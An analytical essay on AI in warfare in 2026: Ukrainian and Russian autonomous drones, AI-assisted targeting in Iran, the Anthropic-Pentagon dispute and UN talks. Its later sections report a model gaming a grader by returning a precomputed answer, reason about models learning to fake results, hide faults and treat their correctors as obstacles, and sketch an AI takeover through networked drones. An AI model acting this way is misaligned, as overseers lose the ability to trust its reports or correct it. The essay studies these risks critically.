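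Kirichenko quotes two Ukrainian drone pilots who did not want to let AI choose targets. One accepted help with targeting only after a person had identified the threat, and the other thought algorithms shouldn't be trusted with human lives. Bondar still insisted that there were no "killer robots" on the Ukrainian battlefield when she spoke to Nover for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

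### Tuck's book on the war

Tuck published his second book on AI, *KI und der moderne Krieg* ("AI and modern war"), with Econ. The speaker agencies London Speaker Bureau and Champions Speakers date it to 2023, and CSA dates it to 2024. 2023 is more likely, because London Speaker Bureau correctly dates *Evolution ohne uns* to 2016, while CSA dates that book a year late. If the second book did come out in 2023, Tuck finished it before most of the terminal guidance described above had reached the front.

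He researched it on the battlefields of Ukraine, according to Premium Speakers. Its description of his lecture "The New Balance of Power" gives the best idea of what he reports. According to that description, drones with "swarm intelligence" gather strategic intelligence, 15,000 special forces units fly surveillance and suicide drones over Ukraine, and submarine drones threaten the Russian navy. In Gaza, software compares new aerial pictures with old ones to find where people are digging tunnels.

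The example from Gaza is plausible and describes ordinary decision support, in which the software marks what has changed and an analyst works out why. The other examples are less reliable. The figure of 15,000 may come from OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that collects video from more than 15,000 frontline drone crews and had gathered two million hours of it to train AI. But a drone crew is a few soldiers, seldom from the special forces. Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another instead of each being flown by a pilot, and most drones over Ukraine had a pilot each. In 2025 the commander of a Ukrainian drone unit was still describing coordinated swarms to Kirichenko as the future, although *The Wall Street Journal* reported that September that some units had begun using them, usually with about three drones. At sea, Ukraine did most of its damage with remotely steered, uncrewed surface boats.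 It did not announce its first successful attack by an underwater drone, on a submarine in Novorossiysk, until December 2025.

Tuck's subject has changed. An older CSA list of his topics, from when his TEDx talk had 1.5 million views, included "Humanity's Most Serious Challenge" and "How Dangerous is Autonomous AI?". The agency's 2026 list starts with health and modern warfare, and none of its topics is about the survival of humanity. The Premium Speakers lecture is billed as examining, "weapon for weapon", how AI shifts the balance between east and west. That covers the part of Tuck's earlier argument about armies handing over decisions because their rivals do, but leaves out the part about a machine that finds that people are in its way.

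The lists show a change of emphasis in Tuck's lectures, but they contain no retraction of his older warning and no new argument that connects the drones in Ukraine with human extinction. The older list already included a lecture on the AI race between China and the United States, and AI Speakers Agency still advertises him on the "critical risks" that AI poses to humanity, though its page has no date. Agencies also sell what clients want to hear about, and after 2022 many clients wanted to hear about Ukraine.

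### Targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to *The Washington Post*, the Maven Smart System, which by then included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that people made the final decisions and that AI had reduced work that used to take hours or days to seconds.

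A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war. Targets approved years earlier can be out of date. On the first day a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children, according to Iranian officials. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed US forces, which had relied on outdated intelligence that treated the school as part of the naval base next door. The report did not establish that AI had proposed the school. A careful analyst with a recent satellite picture could have found the mistake, and so could well-designed software, but a system that only ranks targets faster would speed up the strike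 without correcting the error.

Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now object to using language models in targeting, even when the models work as intended. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which they argue that the "sheer speed and scale" of these systems may make it impossible to respect the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions.

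### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators told Kramer that no pilot had guided it (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026).

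The drones that investigators recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its owners had not encrypted it, so the investigators could see its stored pictures of the terrain and code that, they said, listed the kinds of target the drone could recognise.

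From this they reconstructed the attack. Before launch, people chose the petrol station and loaded the route. In flight, the software compared the camera's view with the stored pictures to stay on course. Near the station it was supposed to find something it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank, and dive at it. The drone is an autonomous weapon system because the software marked the target, which a pilot does with ordinary terminal guidance.

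Some doubts remain. The two wrecks that *Times* reporters examined came from other drones, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed the identity of the module in the photographs, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, and Russia has not acknowledged the attack. A missing antenna is weak evidence of autonomy by itself, because a drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need one either. It is also unclear whether the software had picked out a tank before the drone hit the wall. If it hadn't, the three died because an autonomous weapon went off course, not because of the target it chose.

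Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports the broader view that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That is wrong if landmines count, since they have killed many Ukrainians without anyone approving the explosion.

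Whatever the software did, people sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials say Russia has been testing these drones on fuel pumps, propane tanks and recruitment centres. A drone that worked perfectly might have killed more people.

Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets in Crimea, and Yildirim says the tests caused no civilian casualties. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's new AI centre, told AP (2026) in April that Ukraine had to decide faster than its enemy to survive, though full use of AI on the battlefield might be several years away. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by October President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

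### Error, speed and escape

Faster software can lead to more wrong attacks even while it becomes more accurate. Suppose it proposes N targets, a share e of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. Then

wrong attacks = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that software proposes 100 attacks, 10 per cent of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors. Two wrong attacks go ahead. If improved software gets only 5 per cent wrong but makes 1,000 proposals in the same time, and hurried reviewers catch just 20 per cent of the errors, 40 wrong attacks go ahead. Lavender's twenty seconds and Maven's target of 1,000 decisions an hour both push towards this kind of hurried review. An army could avoid the increase in wrong attacks by adding reviewers or approving fewer targets, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

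The drones in Ukraine weaken human control in a different way. Jamming cuts the link between drone and operator, so engineers build drones that can work without it, and the enemy has good reason to copy them. Tuck claims that armies will keep handing decisions to machines, and this supports him better than any of his examples from 2016.

None of these cases shows a weapon escaping its operators' control. The only drone that fought its operator was the one in Hamilton's story. The closest real case is the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which nobody could have called back after launch. But its builders left out the antenna on purpose, and nobody can call back an artillery shell either. Loss of control, in the sense that matters for Tuck's larger warning, means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The Russian crews could still change the list of targets, load another route or leave the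 next drone on the ground.

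## Where the danger lies: Tuck's view and its rivals in 2026

The military is central to Tuck's warning. Armies fund AI research and want machines to make the decision to kill, and he believes this will lead AI to turn on people sooner. Arms-control advocates share his fear of the weapons, but their fear doesn't depend on superintelligence. Some military scholars think he overestimates how much control armies will give to machines. Many AI safety researchers also fear a takeover, but expect it to come from general models that companies train for ordinary customers.

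### Cheap killing and fast escalation

Stuart Russell, who signed the 2015 open letter, fears weapons that let a few people kill a great many. A pilot flies one attack drone at a time, so a thousand simultaneous attacks take about a thousand pilots. If each drone finds its own victim, a handful of people can launch a thousand or a million. Russell said in his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures that a shipping container could hold a million small drones, each with a few grams of explosive. If one in ten worked, a container could kill 100,000 people.

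Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's 2012 directive, objected to this scenario in 2017. He argued that small drones don't fly far, that nets and walls stop them, and that governments have no reason to give terrorists millions of them. Nets protect a barracks better than a city, though, and the cheap computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones suggest that prices have since fallen, which supports Russell's argument. But that attack involved only about six drones, and nobody has shown that any army owns a million of them.

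Michael Klare, a retired professor of peace studies who writes for the Arms Control Association, worries more about machines that react to one another. His op-ed, Inkstick's *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* (2024), concedes that drones remain largely under human control, then asks readers to imagine a war in which the drones control people. That sounds like Tuck, but escalation can happen without any machine wanting power. Suppose one army's drones answer every hostile move with one that is a times as strong, and the other army's drones answer with one b times as strong. After n exchanges,

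level of violence = starting level × (a × b)ⁿ

If a and b are both 1.1, ten exchanges multiply the violence by 6.7. The two governments have ten days to telephone each other if each exchange takes a day, but only ten seconds if each takes a second.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested something similar in 2024 by letting language models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five models tended to escalate, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Those models are old now, and a game is a poor guide to what a defence ministry would install. States also escalated to a world war in 1914 without software. Commanders can cap the response or build in a pause, as regulators did for share trading after 2010, but each side must set its cap without knowing whether the enemy has one.

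Russell also fears superintelligence, but he treats it as a separate problem because designers could give a very capable system the wrong goal even in a world without armed drones.

### Will armies hand over the decisions?

Anthony King, professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, doubts that machines are about to take over war. In *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) argues that armed forces use AI to process data faster and in larger quantities than people can, and that human commanders will go on making the decisions. He drew on interviews with 126 people in armed forces, ministries, think tanks and technology companies, according to a review of the book in India's World. He reasons that AI that learns from data is good at recognising patterns but can't reinterpret ambiguous situations, that war is full of such situations, and that the enemy deliberately tampers with the data.

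Most military AI fits this description. Maven and Lavender both propose targets to people, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* reports that King examined both and found that people remained in control. However, people reviewed Lavender's names hurriedly, which gave them only limited control. At the University of Exeter's launch of the book, panellist Rob Bassett Cross named a more practical obstacle, the difficulty of producing good data for the battlefield.

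The attack in Zaporizhzhia, about a year after the book came out, is harder to reconcile with King's argument. His publisher says AI will not replace "human commanders and combatants", but the software on that drone did replace a combatant, its pilot. King could answer that people still chose the petrol station and that no general gave up any authority, which is true. But he infers from the software's poor judgement that armies won't rely on it, and that doesn't follow when jamming blocks the pilot's commands, because the unit then has only the software to rely on.

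In an invented example, jamming lets through 10 of 100 piloted drones, and 95 per cent of those hit a proper target, which gives 9.5 good hits and 0.5 bad ones. Of 100 drones that steer themselves and choose their own targets, 80 get through but only 70 per cent of those hit a proper target, which gives 56 good hits and 24 bad ones. An army that counts destroyed targets will choose the autonomous drones, although they cause 48 times as many bad hits.

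*Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, telling *The Guardian*, "We strive for full autonomy." At talks in Geneva in November 2026, activists said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but not on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

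King still describes most military AI correctly, but his premise that AI is narrow is less accurate now. Claude, which reportedly helped to rank targets in Iran, is a general language model that can also write software and plan. King expects such models to remain decision-support tools. They may, but that now depends more on what armies choose than on the software's limits.

### A takeover that needs no army

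Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported that his concern stems from how models are trained. Companies give a general model tasks, grade the results and strengthen whatever behaviour earned high grades, but a model can earn high grades without doing good work.

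Say the model can honestly solve a share s of its tasks, and the graders catch a share c of faked solutions. Faking earns more than honest work when

1 − c > s

If the model solves 60 per cent of tasks and graders catch 30 per cent of fakes, faking succeeds 70 per cent of the time, more often than honest attempts do, so training strengthens it. Better graders catch more fakes. But harder tasks tend to lower both rates, because the model solves fewer of them and people find the answers harder to check.

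This happens in practice. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR described a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, was told to make a program run faster. Instead, the model found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed and returned that.

A model that steals a test answer is far from taking over. To do that, it would have to pursue scores, or some other goal it picked up in training, outside the tests as well, recognise that the people who can correct it are an obstacle, and be capable of defeating them. Developers might notice and fix the fault at any point before that, as they have fixed others. Christiano would answer that a more capable model has better reasons to hide the fault and more skill at hiding it. His figure of three years is an informed judgement, and nobody can derive it from cases like o3's.

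Tuck's machine that cleans the environment by removing people resembles Christiano's account, except that Tuck's engineers chose the machine's goal, while nobody chose the goal in Christiano's. Neither scenario requires military involvement. A hospital that bought a model with this fault would have the same problem as an army, and companies would still be training AI if every army gave it up.

### Who builds the strongest systems

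Tuck's view that military research drives AI fits earlier decades well. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for much of the early work in American universities, and its desert races of 2004 and 2005 gave self-driving cars their start. But the design behind today's language models came from Google researchers in 2017.

The budgets have moved the same way. DARPA spends roughly $4 billion a year on all its research, including AI. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, most of it for unmanned aircraft. Its 2027 request included more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare, though nearly all of that depended on a special spending bill. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta said they would together invest about $650 billion that year, mainly in data centres. That is almost fifty times the Pentagon's 2026 request and more than ten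 times its 2027 request.

The comparison is rough because the data centres also serve ordinary business customers and much of the Pentagon's money buys airframes and boats. A more careful count would probably widen the gap, since an airframe adds nothing to a model's intelligence. State and company are harder to separate in China, so the American figures aren't enough to draw a conclusion about the whole world.

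The Pentagon mostly buys what companies have already built. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following February, Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors, 150 times the maximum value of its contract.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

That February, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them, according to the court opinion summarised in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

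Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but he did not reject such weapons on principle and offered to help with research to improve reliability. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier shouldn't decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. It also had a practical reason, since a commander would not want to discover a restriction in the middle of an attack. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users had set, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed the model's use in an overseas operation already under way.

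President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said its contract also kept its models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a human in the loop, this restriction may rule out very little.

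Anthropic sued in March, and two courts have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, out of "a desire to make a public example" of it. Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the Pentagon may still drop Claude and choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate, narrower case. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law on supply chains, and left it to the president and the secretary to balance the competing risks.

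As a result, the military and its contractors cannot use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

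The case mostly counts against Tuck's claim that military work drives the danger. The Pentagon did not build Claude or pay for most of it, and it could cut Anthropic off without stopping the company's research. The two sides also did not argue about how Anthropic trains its models, which is where Christiano locates the risk. Removing the contract restrictions on Claude would not change its weights or its hidden faults.

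Tuck's remedy, control within the industry, fares no better. Here a company attempted it and lost the customer, and a competitor took the work.

### What rivalry, secrecy and weapons add

The same case is also Tuck's best evidence, because it shows a government penalising a company that kept a limit on autonomous weapons. Other companies can infer that they risk the same penalty. Governments act this way largely because of their rivals. Robert Work was thinking of those rivals in 2016 when he left open whether machines might one day be given the authority to kill.

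*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety work to do, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus s finishes first, and its AI then avoids disaster with probability s. If two bitter rivals know each other's skill, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 can choose s = 0.3 and still win, but a leader who is ahead by only 0.05 can do almost no safety work without losing. Real developers surely care more about surviving than these rivals do, but it is plausible that a smaller lead means less safety work, and this applies to companies as well as states.

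Secrecy makes failures harder to correct. METR could describe how o3 cheated because it had access to the model and could publish. If a model cheats in the same way while sorting intelligence on a classified network, very few people will find out, and perhaps none of them will be free to warn other users. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* adds that contractors may now be more careful about making disputes with the Pentagon public. In the race model, however, teams choose less safety the more they know about one another's abilities. Governments would therefore do well to share news of accidents and say less about how far ahead they are, but armies tend to hide their accidents and advertise their strength.

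Then there are the weapons. For any AI system,

expected deaths = probability of failure × deaths if it fails

Connecting a model to weapons makes its errors more harmful, even if the error rate stays the same. A model that misreads a warehouse order sends somebody the wrong parcel, but one with the same error rate in a targeting system kills people. Connecting models to weapons could also help an AI system that was trying to take over. Without existing weapons, it would have to build some or persuade people to act for it, but if an army had a million networked drones, a single successful intrusion might be enough. A superintelligence might manage without the drones, but a system only somewhat more capable than people might not, so the drones Tuck warns about matter a good deal in that case.

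All this gives the military a way to make the danger worse. Tuck's argument also requires the military to be the source of the danger, but the companies have the money and the strongest models, which makes them the more likely source.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference in November was the last good chance to meet that deadline.

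Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting such negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. Washington has long argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons, and that new rules could ban software that would spare civilians.

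In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes how the wording changed through the last night. By his account, the majority first gave up "protocol", which would have meant a binding text, for "instrument". At about two in the morning the draft still said that states would "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

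The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to draw up an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, but left open whether it will be legally binding. The chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one among themselves outside the convention, as other groups of states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties led many armies to destroy their stocks, but the United States and Russia joined neither.

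A treaty would most directly address weapons that kill the wrong people. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't predict, and limiting the rest to certain targets, places and periods. These rules would cover Russell's container of drones, and mass production is hard to hide from inspectors. They would do less to stop a state from deliberately sending a drone to a petrol station, and they wouldn't affect attacks that use Lavender or Maven, because a person approves each one.

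Rules could also slow the competition that weakens human control, if each side could check that the other was complying. Checking is difficult because a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a few lines of software, which an army can change overnight. A ban on drone attacks without human approval might still help prevent the kind of escalation Klare describes, if both sides kept to it during a crisis.

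The Geneva negotiations do not cover the danger Christiano describes. A company could follow every rule proposed there, sell nothing to any army, and still train a general model that learns to deceive the people who grade it.
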